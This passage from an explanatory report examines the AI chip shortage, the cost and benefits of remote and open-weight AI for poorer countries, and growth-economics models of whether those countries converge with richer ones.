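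Better chips also help ease the shortage. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that the computing power a dollar buys has doubled about every two and a half years. Developers typically use a leading chip to train frontier models for about four years after its release, and it remains useful for other work afterwards. In a normal market, older chips might then become cheap for people who only want to run models. The shortage has delayed this because owners are keeping their older chips. Meta, for instance, plans to use some older data centres for longer than it intended because it cannot get new servers fast enough.

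A fall in demand could end the shortage sooner than new factories could. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed that the five hyperscalers' capital spending was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, which would leave them more dependent on borrowing or savings. Investors grew nervous, and the PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (24/7 Wall St., December 2026).

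The chip industry has a history of building too much. During the COVID-19 pandemic, worried customers placed the same order with several suppliers, and manufacturers expanded to meet demand inflated by these duplicate orders. Similar cycles reduced the number of large memory makers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three. This history is one reason manufacturers were slow to expand after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. If AI companies are now ordering more than they can use, prices could fall quickly.

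Poorer countries might gain less from a crash than from new factories. Either would make compute cheaper, but after a crash manufacturers would cancel expansions, and growth in new compute might drop below the 44% a year in the example. Countries could rent cheaply for a while and then face another shortage.

### Why it could last

TSMC sees no sign of weaker demand, despite the fall in share prices. *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (박, 2026), a Korean report on the same October call, says the company checks its customers' finances, building sites and power supply before it plans new capacity. It also sent a team to the United States to look at data centres and electricity. TSMC found that demand exceeded supply, and it expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. In April its chief executive had suggested that supply could meet demand in 2027, so the expected end of the shortage has moved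 back by at least a year in six months.

*台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) gives a less definite account of the October call, reporting that the chief executive called the gap large but could not tell whether it would widen or narrow. TSMC also has an interest in sounding confident, since its share price depends on AI. Its spending is better evidence than its statements, because TSMC would bear much of the cost of empty factories.

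Agents are the main reason to expect demand for compute to keep growing, because people have only begun to use them for everyday work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month. That pace cannot last long, but their usage may be an early sign of what other office workers will want. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

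The two companies' share of the total is also growing. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that they used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and their compute grew a third faster than the world's, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that they could grow only as fast as the industry. Epoch AI doubts that this can continue for long without an economic transformation, because annual spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion, or nearly 1% of the world's economic output.

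These companies use part of their compute to answer requests from customers in many countries, so not all of it is lost to the rest of the world. But anyone who wants to rent chips for their own purposes, such as training a model in a local language, would have to compete for the compute these companies don't take.

Fabs take so long to build that new supply alone is unlikely to end the shortage before 2028. If it ends earlier, the most likely cause is a fall in demand.

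### What to watch

Rental prices and the growth of new compute are more informative when considered together. The computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two and a half years, so the rent for an existing chip should fall by about 25% a year in a balanced market. A smaller fall, or a rise, suggests that compute is becoming scarcer.

| Rent for an existing chip | Growth in new compute | Likely explanation |
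|---|---|---|
| Rising, or falling slowly | About 2.5 times a year or more | Demand is growing faster than a rapidly growing supply |
| Rising, or falling slowly | Much slower | Factories, memory or power are holding back supply |
| Falling by more than a quarter a year | About 2.5 times a year or more | Supply is catching up |
| Falling by more than a quarter a year | Much slower | Buyers are pulling back and some chips are idle |

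In spring 2026 the market matched the top row. Idle 3-nanometre lines at TSMC or cancelled memory orders would be early signs of a change, because manufacturers make these parts months before anyone installs the finished chip. Share prices are less reliable, since they can fall on expectations of lower profits even while every chip is still selling.

For poorer countries, the price of a basic smartphone matters as much, and it should fall again once memory is plentiful. So do the number of licences the American government grants to local companies in the five countries under its new rule, and the time each application takes. If compute becomes cheap worldwide but those companies still cannot buy it, the cause will be American policy, which a government can change much faster than a manufacturer can build a fab.

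## Can a country benefit from AI that runs abroad?

Hundreds of millions of people already use AI that runs in another country. The more they gain from this access, and the harder it is for someone else to cut it off, the weaker the claim that the benefits go to whoever holds the compute.

In November 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, a United Nations (UN) body, published a brief on how countries can build AI capacity. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports the panel's conclusion that countries can use existing AI systems, run or adapt open models, or build their own, and should choose based on the problem they want to solve. The panel also found that access alone does not ensure any benefit, according to the UN Innovation Network's summary of the findings, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*.

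### Renting, downloading and copying

The simplest arrangement is remote access. A clinic in Lagos can send a question over the internet to a model in Virginia and pay the provider for each token of input and output. The clinic needs a device and a connection. Some services need even less, including two described in the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), a study of what AI means for low- and middle-income countries. Rori, a mathematics tutor for children in Ghana, runs on a large model in the cloud, but children use it by text message on basic phones. Ask Viamo Anything answers spoken questions over an ordinary voice call, so its users need neither the internet nor the ability to read.

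A country can also download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines. The hardware this takes depends mainly on how many weights the model has, because the machine must hold all of them in memory. The World Bank gives these rough sizes:

| Number of weights | Memory needed | Where the model can run | Connection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 billion | 2–20 gigabytes | Phone or laptop | None |
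| 10–100 billion | 20–200 gigabytes | One server | Local network |
| More than 100 billion | More than 200 gigabytes | Data centre | Constant internet |

Models of a given ability have been shrinking quickly, which moves them up this table. In 2022 the smallest model about as capable as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion weights, and by 2024 the smallest had 3.8 billion. At two bytes per weight, the 2024 model takes up 7.6 gigabytes. Storing each weight less precisely, in half a byte, cuts this to about 1.9 gigabytes with some loss of quality. Work that needed a data centre in 2022 could therefore run on a laptop or a good phone two years later.

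The World Bank recommends "small AI" for most poorer countries, but it uses the term for systems that run in different places. Nuru, which diagnoses crop disease from a photograph of a leaf, and Cough Against TB, which screens for tuberculosis from the sound of a cough, run on a phone without a connection. PROMPTS, which answers questions from new and expectant mothers in Kenya, runs on its own server. Rori and Ask Viamo Anything use large models in the cloud, so they still depend on big data centres.

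Paying a provider by the token can be cheaper than running a model locally. Renting one Nvidia B200 chip for a year cost about $44,000 at March 2026 prices. At $0.50 per million tokens, that would buy 88 billion tokens, enough for about 4,800 people who each use 50,000 tokens a day. A ministry with 500 users should probably pay by the token, unless it wants to keep its data in the country. With 50,000 users, it might save money by running its own model, if its chips could keep up with the requests.

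People can even benefit from AI without using it, by copying what it has produced. A mathematical proof, a computer program or a drug formula may cost a lot to develop but almost nothing to copy. For example, Google DeepMind used AI to predict the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and any laboratory can download them for free. Or suppose an AI agent spends 30 days writing a record-keeping program for clinics, using 5 million tokens a day at $5 per million. The tokens cost $750, or 7.5 cents per clinic if 10,000 clinics adopt the program. The clinics can run it on their old computers, without AI chips.

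Physical products are harder to share. The World Bank cites human trials of new drugs as a bottleneck that AI does not remove. Someone then has to manufacture the drug, and a patent may keep its price high. A new crop variety has to suit the local soil and climate. Developers also have more reason to work on the problems of customers who can pay. The World Bank observes that commercial AI in rich countries mostly aims to save expensive labour, while poorer countries more often need to make up for a lack of skilled people.

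### What a year of use costs

Since providers charge by the token, a year's bill is

tokens per day × 365 × price per token.

The table compares someone who uses a basic assistant with someone who keeps an agent busy on a stronger model. An agent uses far more tokens because the model usually rereads much of what came before at each step. The prices are illustrative round numbers. Ethiopia's GDP per head is about $1,270 a year, judging by the estimate that an $18 monthly bill was 17% of it.

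| | Assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per day | 50,000 | 5 million |
| Price per million tokens | $0.50 | $5 |
| Cost per year | about $9 | about $9,100 |
| Compared with GDP per head in Ethiopia | 0.7% | 7 times |
| Compared with GDP per head in a country half as rich | 1.4% | 14 times |

The agent costs 1,000 times as much as the assistant, because it uses 100 times as many tokens and each costs ten times as much.

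Few people would go without a useful assistant to save $9 a year. A $100 phone that lasts three years costs nearly four times as much per year, before mobile data. Governments could afford the assistant too. Giving ten thousand Ethiopian nurses two million tokens a month each would cost $120,000 a year at $0.50 per million. The same use of a leading model would have cost $2.2 million a year at early 2025 prices. A $0.50 model would be weaker than today's best but should be far more capable than the first ChatGPT, since the World Bank reports that a million tokens from a model at the first ChatGPT's level cost only a few cents by 2024.

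The agent is harder to justify in poorer countries, where wages are lower. An American company that pays an office worker $60,000 a year would gain from a $9,100 agent once it did about a sixth of that person's work. In Ethiopia, the agent would have to do the work of seven people earning the average income. Companies in poorer countries have already chosen not to buy machines for this reason. Automated cutting and sewing equipment has existed for decades, but the World Bank notes that garment makers in Bangladesh, Cambodia and Vietnam seldom use it because local labour is cheaper. An Ethiopian company might still pay for an agent that does something nobody nearby can do, such as specialised engineering.

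### How fast the price of a given ability falls

The agent will get cheaper. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* is more cautious, reporting a fall of more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, or at least threefold a year. The rate varied widely between tasks.

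In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found that the prices sellers charge for tokens fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, or nearly threefold a year. Prices halved every 1.10 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class. These rates are slower than Epoch AI's, probably because the models in each class improve every year, so buyers get better models as well as lower prices.

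The difference strongly affects how soon an Ethiopian could afford the agent. If "affordable" means 1% of GDP per head, or about $13 a year, the price would have to fall about 720-fold.

| Rate of fall | Years until the agent costs 1% of Ethiopia's GDP per head |
|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | 3 |
| Fivefold a year | 4 |
| Halving every 1.10 years | 10 |
| Halving every 1.55 years | 15 |

The faster rates apply to a person who wants an agent only as good as today's, but they may not last. Epoch AI suspects that models below a certain size cannot be good general agents, however well developers train them. Small models that learn from larger ones also do especially well on benchmarks (standard tests of ability) but tend to be more brittle in use, so the measured fall may overstate the real one.

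Meanwhile, the best models will have improved. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen very fast, but that much of the progress at the top had come from models that cost more to use. Falling prices therefore let poorer users reach each level of ability a few years late, but don't necessarily shorten the delay.

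### What happened when people tried it

Rori, an AI maths tutor, has some of the best evidence of benefit of any AI tool in a poorer country. In a randomised trial in Ghana, pupils used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months, or about 35 hours. Their maths scores rose by about as much as in an extra year of school, and the service cost about $5 per pupil to run. The model ran in the cloud, so the trial is direct evidence that children can gain from compute their country doesn't have.

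PROMPTS, a maternal health service from the Kenyan non-profit Jacaranda Health, is a test of the open-weight route. Jacaranda adapted Llama, a model Meta had trained in the United States, to Swahili. In a randomised trial across 40 Kenyan health facilities, mothers with access to PROMPTS learned more about their health and sought care more often than those without it. More than 3 million users have since enrolled.

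Other results in the World Bank's study are harder to interpret. In the Indian state of Telangana, farmers who received AI weather forecasts changed their plans, with some spending up to a third more on their farms and others saving up to $560 net. These are the largest effects, so a typical farmer probably gained less. In Bangladesh, AI helped clinics screen nearly 40% more patients a day for diabetic eye disease, but faster screening improves health only if the patients then get treatment. Cough Against TB flagged nine in ten people who had tuberculosis, which is good enough to choose whom to test further, but that figure doesn't show how many healthy people it also flagged.

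In a Kenyan trial, small business owners could ask an AI assistant on WhatsApp about stock, customers and marketing. Only those whose businesses were already doing well benefited, because they were better at choosing which advice to follow. If this pattern is common, cheap access to AI could increase inequality within poor countries while reducing it between countries.

Most AI tools have no such evidence. The World Bank found that only 0.2% of published articles on AI in health care measured the effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. The successful trials show that people can benefit from AI trained or run abroad, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens. The World Bank concedes that firm evidence of faster growth or better public services on a large scale is hard to find.

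### Electricity, connections and skills

In low-income countries, less than half the population has electricity and only about a quarter has internet access. Worldwide, 3.4 billion people do not have mobile internet, but 3.1 billion of them live within range of a signal. More phone masts would therefore bring a signal to fewer than a tenth of them. The rest are offline for other reasons, such as cost.

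Electricity access is hard to extend partly because of how governments subsidize it. Many poorer countries require state-owned utilities to sell power to rural households below the market price and promise to refund the difference. Refunds often come late, so utilities lose money on every extra unit they sell in the countryside and respond by rationing supply. Remote access to AI helps a little. A model hosted in Virginia keeps running during a power cut in Lagos, and a user there needs only a charged phone, while a local server would need power all day.

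These problems combine in Sub-Saharan Africa. According to the World Bank, about a third of rural schools there have no regular electricity, and two-thirds have no consistent internet access. Across the region, 89% of ten-year-olds cannot read and understand a simple text. A tutor that works by text message can't do much for them until they can read, although one that speaks might. Brookings reports that across 15 African countries, only 9% of people aged 15 to 24 have basic computer skills.

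Even a well-equipped clinic may struggle to use AI, for reasons that have nothing to do with a shortage of AI chips. When nurses used a Google Health system to screen patients for diabetic eye disease, it rejected more than a fifth of their photographs because the lighting differed from that in Google's training images. Uploads that had taken seconds in the laboratory took more than a minute, and one clinic lost its connection for two hours.

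In October 2026 the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* drew the same conclusion from a review of several regions. Cloud services have made powerful AI cheap enough that the technology is no longer the main obstacle. In Sub-Saharan Africa, where about 900 million people are offline, the World Bank gives electricity, connections, affordable devices and data in local languages higher priority than building frontier models. In South Asia, it says unreliable power, slow broadband and adult illiteracy keep firms' use of AI basic.

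This is a serious problem for the argument that concentrated compute keeps poorer countries from benefiting from AI. If Ghana had a hundred times as many AI chips, most of the people there who cannot use AI today still could not use it. But the World Bank's conclusion fits assistants better than agents. For a company that already has power, broadband and trained staff, the main constraint may be the price of tokens.

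### Languages and local practice

The UN panel found that AI systems perform much worse in many underrepresented languages. Their safety protections are also easier to get around in some languages with little digital text. The World Bank reports that even the largest models do far worse in African languages than in English or French.

Some users pay more for this worse service. Models trained mainly on the Latin alphabet tend to split text in other scripts into many more tokens, and providers charge by the token. Amharic, Ethiopia's most widely used official language, has its own script. If an Amharic conversation took four times as many tokens as the same one in English, the $9 assistant would cost about $36 a year.

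Translation is not always enough, because models also learn local habits from their training data. In Nigeria, a medical AI system trained on data from rich countries recommended too many laboratory tests. In Bangladesh, an AI system that used mobile phone data was worse than traditional methods at identifying poor households for cash payments.

Developers can adapt a model to fix some of these faults, and the methods differ greatly in cost:

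- Fine-tuning trains an existing model a little further on a small, specialised set of examples. A small model that researchers fine-tuned in this way was better than a much larger one at spotting hate speech on Nigerian Twitter.
- Continued pre-training feeds an existing model a large new body of text. Nearly 200 people from 15 countries built Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, in this way from Meta's Llama 3.
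- Training from scratch costs the most. For its Indian-language models, the company Sarvam AI had the use of more than 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips for six months.

Fine-tuning and continued pre-training start from a model that somebody else paid to train, so a country that uses them gains from the concentration of compute. According to the UN panel, developers can adapt modest open language models with rented compute and carefully chosen local data. The panel considers data the most reusable investment a country can make, and currently the least funded.

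Companies may never pay for this work, because the speakers of a small language are often too poor for serving them to be profitable. The World Bank expects that governments will have to fund some of it. This is a much smaller task than paying for a frontier model, but it still needs people who speak the language and understand the technology.

### What a supplier or a government could take away

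Anyone who rents AI from abroad depends on the company that runs it and on the government with power over that company. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* that American export controls on chips have made governments more afraid that another country could cut them off from technology they need. Governments also fear that a foreign court or government might read their data.

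Governments and companies already limit remote access to AI. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and the American government's November 2026 rule restricting chip rentals abroad mainly affects Chinese companies. The rule did not target any poor country, but it showed that the United States is willing to restrict the use of chips as well as their sale, so a country in a dispute with the United States has reason to worry about its own access.

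Poorer users are more likely to face rationing, as Nigerian programmers did when Anthropic tightened Claude's limits at peak hours in March 2026. Prices can also rise. The investor Tunguz (2026) calculated in May that Google's prices for its AI models were tripling each year, and that the price of OpenAI's leading model had fallen and then risen. Anthropic had held its prices steady, except for cuts to its most powerful models. Model prices can rise even while the price of a given ability falls rapidly, because newer models do more. But a hospital that has built its records system around one company's model can't always stay with last year's version, since providers eventually retire old models.

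Finally, developers decide which models to sell. They may keep the strongest for their own staff, or offer it only to selected customers, because they fear misuse or cannot serve everyone. The practice goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 model for nine months. Banks in poorer countries could suffer most from this if attackers got an equally strong model before the banks could use one to find weaknesses in their own software.

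The UN panel that was fairly optimistic in November had warned in July of a risk that poorer nations would be unable to build, inspect or audit the AI systems they depend on (The Next Web, 2026). The two positions are consistent. The November brief was about whether a country can find some route to useful AI, and a ministry can get good answers from a foreign model without being able to check how it works.

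### Several suppliers and older models

Tanner and colleagues call complete independence "structurally infeasible for almost any country" because AI depends on minerals, chips, networks, data and skills from all over the world. They recommend what they call managed interdependence, in which a government lists what it depends on and from whom, then finds more suppliers and insists on technical standards that make it easy to switch. The think tanks behind the study, Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies, receive donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which would gain if governments kept buying abroad. Still, the World Bank gives much the same advice.

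A second supplier protects against some dangers and not others, and so does an open model that a country has already downloaded:

| What goes wrong | Does a second supplier help? | Does a downloaded open model help? |
|---|---|---|
| One company ends its service or raises its price | Yes | Yes |
| A government orders its companies to stop serving a country | Only if the second supplier answers to another government | Yes, but new versions may not follow |
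| A shortage of chips raises prices everywhere | Very little | Yes, if the country already has the hardware |
| Developers hold back their strongest models | Only if a rival sells one as strong | Not until open models catch up |

American law probably reaches about 85% of the world's AI compute, so a country that wants protection from the US government would have to include Chinese suppliers. But the World Bank warns that systems from rival countries may not work together and may come with conflicting rules.

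Open models give better protection, because nobody can recall a file that a country has copied. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several measures. Larger open models, which need a server or a small cluster, should trail by less. A country that lost all access to American services would therefore still have AI roughly as good as the richest countries had some months earlier.

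How much this delay hurts depends on the task. A teacher who plans lessons with last year's model loses very little, but a bank that relies on one to defend itself against attackers who have the newest models could lose a lot. The delay may also be longer than measured, because researchers can compare open models only with models that companies have released. The protection that open models offer lasts only as long as some company with a great deal of compute keeps publishing its weights, which none is required to do.

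Switching also takes preparation. India and Brazil built national payment systems, UPI and Pix, that connect many banks and apps to one shared network, so one provider can replace another without anyone rebuilding the system. The World Bank suggests that governments buy AI in the same way. A ministry would also need its own tests to know whether the replacement works as well as the old model. The UN panel recommends sets of test questions that native speakers help write, and a country can use these on any model, wherever it runs.

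## Does growth economics predict catching up or a lasting gap?

Cheap AI tutors and assistants can make people in poorer countries better off, but the gap with richer countries will still grow if richer countries gain more. Economists call it convergence when poorer countries grow faster than richer ones and income gaps shrink. They expect it mainly because capital earns more where it is scarce and because copying a technology is easier than inventing one, but AI could change both of these conditions.

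### Why poorer countries might grow faster

The argument about capital comes from a model that the economist Robert Solow published in 1956. In a common version, output per worker is

y = A × k^α,

where k is capital per worker (machines, buildings and equipment), A is the level of technology, and α is a number below 1, which economists often set near one-third. Because α is below 1, each extra unit of capital adds less output than the one before. Economists call this diminishing returns.

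Suppose two countries have the same technology, but the second has an eighth as much capital per worker. With α at one-third, the second country produces half as much per worker. But an extra dollar of capital adds four times as much output there as in the richer country. If both invest the same share of their income, the poorer one grows faster.

A country's growth slows as capital builds up, until new investment only replaces worn-out machines and equips new workers. Countries with the same saving rate, population growth and technology should therefore end up with the same income per person, which is called unconditional convergence. If countries differ in these respects, each heads for its own long-run level, and a poor country reliably outgrows a rich one only when those levels are similar. This weaker pattern, called conditional convergence, is compatible with lasting poverty. If capital's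 share of income (α) is one-third, a country whose saving rate is a quarter of an otherwise identical country's ends up with half the income per person.

### Have poorer countries been catching up?

Studies in the 1990s found no unconditional convergence. Kremer, Willis and You (2021), in *Converging to Convergence*, repeated the tests with 25 more years of data. For ten-year periods since 1960, they compared each country's growth with its starting income. Incomes diverged at 0.5% a year between 1985 and 1995, and converged at 0.7% a year between 2005 and 2015.

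At a convergence rate of 0.7% a year, a country with one-sixteenth of the rich countries' income would need about a century to reach one-quarter. At 2%, the usual estimate for conditional convergence, it would need about 35 years.

Both rich and poorer countries contributed to the change. The richest quarter of countries grew fastest in the 1980s and slowest afterwards, while the other three quarters sped up through the 1990s and early 2000s. Policies and institutions also became more alike, converging on 17 of the 20 measures that Kremer and colleagues could compare over time. Some of these measures also stopped predicting growth. In 1985, a country whose political rights score was one standard deviation better could expect 0.6 percentage points more growth a year over the next decade. By 2005, the score predicted almost no difference in growth.

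Kremer and colleagues conclude that unconditional convergence has moved towards conditional convergence. They accept that this could be temporary, caused for example by high commodity prices, although the trend remains when they exclude resource-rich countries.

Acemoglu and Molina (2022) dispute the result in *Comment*, a reply published in the same volume. They argue that it depends on leaving out country fixed effects, which let each country have its own permanent advantages or handicaps. When they include these effects, they find no major change in the pattern of convergence. Kremer and colleagues answer that fixed effects absorb the very differences that a study of convergence should measure, and that the effects themselves converge if they can change from decade to decade. Their answer seems right for benefit sharing, where the question is whether incomes in poor countries approach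 those in rich ones, for whatever reason.

Even so, Imam (2026), in *Convergence from Above*, attributes about a third of the convergence between 1960 and 2019 to weak growth near the top. He estimates the income that each country's investment, population and education would predict, and finds that countries above that level later grew more slowly. If AI speeds up growth in the richest countries, that part of the convergence could disappear.

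The World Bank estimates that the gap in income per head between low-income countries and advanced economies widened by about 10% between 2019 and 2025. According to its June 2026 forecast, reported in BusinessTimes Ug's *World Bank Warns Nearly Half of Developing Economies Are Falling Behind*, almost half of developing economies had not narrowed their gap since 2019. China did narrow its gap, with income per head rising from 29.2% of the American level in 2021 to 33.5% in 2026, according to a commentary on the New Zealand site interest.co.nz.

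Sub-Saharan Africa also missed most of the earlier convergence. In *Are the Poorest Catching Up?*, Cust, Collier and Rivera-Ballesteros put its growth in income per head at 0.8% a year since 1990, half the global rate. Over 35 years, those rates raise income per head by about a third in the region and about three-quarters worldwide.

These figures compare incomes as ratios, and a ratio can improve while the gap in dollars grows. If a country with $60,000 per head grows by 2% and a country with $3,000 grows by 4%, the richer one gains $1,200 and the poorer one $120. AlphaGalileo's *Global North-South income gap has widened dramatically* summarises research by the economists Hickel and Sullivan, who measure the absolute gap and find that rich countries have captured between 4 and 10 times as much income growth as poor ones since 1960, depending on how one converts currencies. National averages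 also leave out inequality within countries, which rose while countries converged, according to *Growing Pains?*, another comment on the work of Kremer and colleagues.

### Late arrival and light use

Solow's argument works best when every country has the same technology, which has never been true. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) measured how 25 technologies, from the mechanised spindles of 1779 to the internet, spread through 139 countries. The curves showing a technology's use over time had much the same shape in different countries. They sat further to the right where the technology had arrived later, and lower where people used less of it even in the long run, after allowing for the country's income.

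Comin and Mestieri call the delay the adoption lag and the height of the curve the intensity of use. The average lag was 42 years, and the average country used a technology 47% as intensively as Western countries did. Their "Western" group is about 17 rich countries, including Japan. Over two centuries the two measures moved in opposite directions. The table applies their fitted trends to a technology invented in 1820 and one invented in 1983.

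| | Invented in 1820 | Invented in 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical adoption lag in Western countries | 37 years | 11 years |
| Typical adoption lag elsewhere | 79 years | 14 years |
| Intensity of use elsewhere, relative to Western countries | 55% | 24% |

New technologies now reach poorer countries almost as soon as richer ones, but people there use them relatively less. The trend in intensity of use is only a rough guide to any one technology, because a technology's date of invention explains about a tenth of the variation in intensity among non-Western countries.

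Comin and Mestieri put these trends into a growth model to estimate their effect on income. The actual ratio of Western to non-Western income per head rose from 1.9 in 1820 to 7.2 in 2000, or 3.9-fold. In the model it rose 2.95-fold, about 75% of the actual increase. Under most of the other assumptions they tried, it rose between 2.5-fold and 3.3-fold. Their 2013 version put the model's share of the increase at 80%.

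Late arrival accounted for about half of the model's nineteenth-century divergence. In the twentieth century, the cause was a widening gap in intensity. If that gap had stayed at its early level, the income ratio in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820.

This accounting does not explain why the gap exists. Comin and Mestieri considered whether newer technologies need more capital, or produce goods that are harder to trade, and found that neither explained the growing gap in intensity. It is therefore uncertain whether AI will follow the pattern.

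So far, the gap between rich and poor countries seems smaller in how many people use AI than in how much they use it. Chatbots reached poorer countries very quickly, and a working-age person in the Global North is only about 1.8 times as likely as one in the South to use AI. But people in the United States used Claude about 13 times as much per person as people in India. Compute matters more for how much people use AI than for whether it reaches them, because a country needs very little compute to have some users but more for every additional hour of use.

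### When the frontier speeds up

In 1966 the economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps proposed a simple equation for how a follower catches up with a technological leader. Let T be the leader's level of technology and A the follower's. Each year the follower closes a fraction f of the gap:

increase in A = f × (T − A).

The further behind a follower country is, the more it can copy and the faster it grows. Nelson and Phelps argued that the speed at which it closes a given gap also depends on education, since educated people take up new methods sooner.

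Meanwhile the leader's technology grows at a rate g. The ratio between the two stops changing once the follower also grows at g, which happens when its yearly increase equals g × A. Setting f × (T − A) equal to g × A and rearranging gives

A ÷ T = f ÷ (f + g).

If the follower closes 5% of its gap each year and the frontier grows by 2% a year, the follower settles at 5 ÷ (5 + 2), or 71% of the frontier. If the frontier grows by 10% a year, the follower settles at 5 ÷ (5 + 10), or 33%. The follower never fully catches up, because the frontier keeps growing.

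In the next table, the frontier starts at 100 and the follower at 71. Frontier growth then jumps from 2% to 10% a year and stays there.

| Years after the jump | Frontier | Follower | Follower relative to frontier | Follower's growth in the next year | Follower if the frontier had stayed at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 71 | 71% | 2.0% | 71 |
| 5 | 161 | 83 | 52% | 4.7% | 79 |
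| 10 | 259 | 109 | 42% | 6.9% | 87 |
| 20 | 673 | 238 | 35% | 9.1% | 106 |

After 20 years, the follower has fallen from 71% of the frontier to 35%, but it is more than twice as well off as it would have been without the jump. Its growth also rises towards 10%. Faster progress at the frontier therefore raises the follower's living standards, but the wider relative gap might weaken its bargaining power.

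Faster growth at the frontier even shortens the follower's lag in years. When the frontier grows by 2%, the follower is where the leader was 17 years earlier. When it grows by 10%, the lag is between 11 and 12 years, but the frontier advances more in each of those years.

If the frontier grew by 10% a year, the follower would have to close 25% of its gap each year, instead of 5%, to stay at 71% of the frontier's level. AI might raise this rate, f, because it can translate manuals, write software and train staff. Anyone can copy an open model in an afternoon, but reorganising a hospital or a tax office around it takes years, and that work probably limits how fast a whole economy catches up.

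The equation covers delay but not intensity. One way to add intensity is to suppose that the follower can reach only a share m of the frontier, because it lacks the money, skills or chips to use new technology as heavily. It then settles at

A ÷ T = m × f ÷ (f + g).

With m at 50% and f at 5%, the follower ends up at 36% of the frontier when g is 2% and at 17% when g is 10%. It eventually grows as fast as the frontier, so the gap lasts but stops widening. The gap keeps widening only if m keeps falling. The argument about AI compute therefore holds only if the shortage of chips in poorer countries gets steadily worse relative to richer countries, and if chips matter so much for income that other technologies can't make up for the shortage.

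### Estimates for AI

Staff at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have made the most detailed estimates of AI's effect on growth across the world. In *The Global Impact of AI*, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) start by assuming that AI will raise American productivity over ten years by 1.5% in their low case and 4.3% in their high case. Two earlier studies of the United States used the same basic method but arrived at 0.7% and 6.8%, because they disagreed about how many tasks AI would affect and how much it would save on each.

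They then scale the American figure for each region:

region's productivity gain = American gain × (region's exposure × preparedness) ÷ (American exposure × preparedness) × access.

Exposure is the share of workers in occupations that AI could affect most. Preparedness is an index that averages scores for digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. The researchers choose the value of access and set it to 1 in most scenarios.

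In services such as education and health care, 47% of workers in low-income countries have jobs highly exposed to AI, compared with 67% in the United States. The preparedness score is about 0.35 in low-income countries and 0.77 in the United States. Multiplying exposure by preparedness gives low-income countries about a third of the American productivity gain. The differences in GDP are smaller, partly because countries in the model trade with one another.

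| Region | Extra GDP after ten years, high case | Low case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging economies in Asia and the former Soviet Union | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |
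| Rest of the world | 2.2% | 0.7% |

Cerutti and colleagues say that the effect in advanced economies could be more than double that in low-income countries. This fits a comparison between the United States and the last row, "rest of the world", which includes Ethiopia and most of the other poorest countries. The "low-income" row covers only eight countries, including Nigeria and Bangladesh, and the European gain is about 1.6 times theirs.

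These differences are small compared with other changes in the world economy. In the high case, AI widens the income ratio between the United States and the last row by about 3% in ten years. The gap between low-income and advanced economies widened by about three times as much between 2019 and 2025, for other reasons. But the estimates date from April 2025, before companies used AI agents widely, and the true effect may be much larger. If AI raised incomes by 54% in the United States and 27% in low-income countries, the gains would still differ by a factor of two, but the income ratio would widen by about 21%.

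Compute appears only in the access number. In one scenario, Cerutti and colleagues keep it at 1 for advanced economies and China but cut it to 0.5 for other emerging economies and low-income countries, on the assumption that export controls and other barriers keep them short of chips, data and infrastructure. These countries' GDP gains fall by about one percentage point on average, and the US gain becomes more than three times that of low-income countries. Because the researchers chose the 0.5 themselves, the scenario can show how much damage a halving would do but not whether a lack of chips would halve the gains.

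Better preparation would also close only part of the gap. Cerutti and colleagues find that large gaps would remain even if each poorer country were as prepared as the best in its group, because its mix of jobs would stay the same.

In *AI and the Global Productivity Divide*, an OECD study of low- and lower-middle-income countries, Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues (2025) break the gain from AI into how much it improves each task, how many of an economy's tasks it can do, and how many firms and people adopt it. They find no clear evidence that the improvement per task differs between rich and poor countries. Poorer countries gain less because more of their people work in farming, manufacturing and low-skill services, and because fewer can adopt AI.

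Their work gives reason to think that the IMF's estimates for the poorest countries are too high. The preparedness index is an average, so good regulation can make up for poor infrastructure in a country's score. But someone without electricity or the ability to read may be unable to use AI, however good the regulation. Chaar and colleagues report that ChatGPT use per person in low-income countries is about a tenth of that in high-income ones, a much larger gap than the one in preparedness.

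They also cite OECD projections that AI will add only 0.05 to 0.3 percentage points to yearly growth over the next decade in countries that lack the skills and infrastructure to go with it. After ten years, such a country would be about 0.5% to 3% richer than it would have been without AI. They expect these countries' weaknesses to outweigh the advantages of young workforces and knowledge that spreads from abroad.

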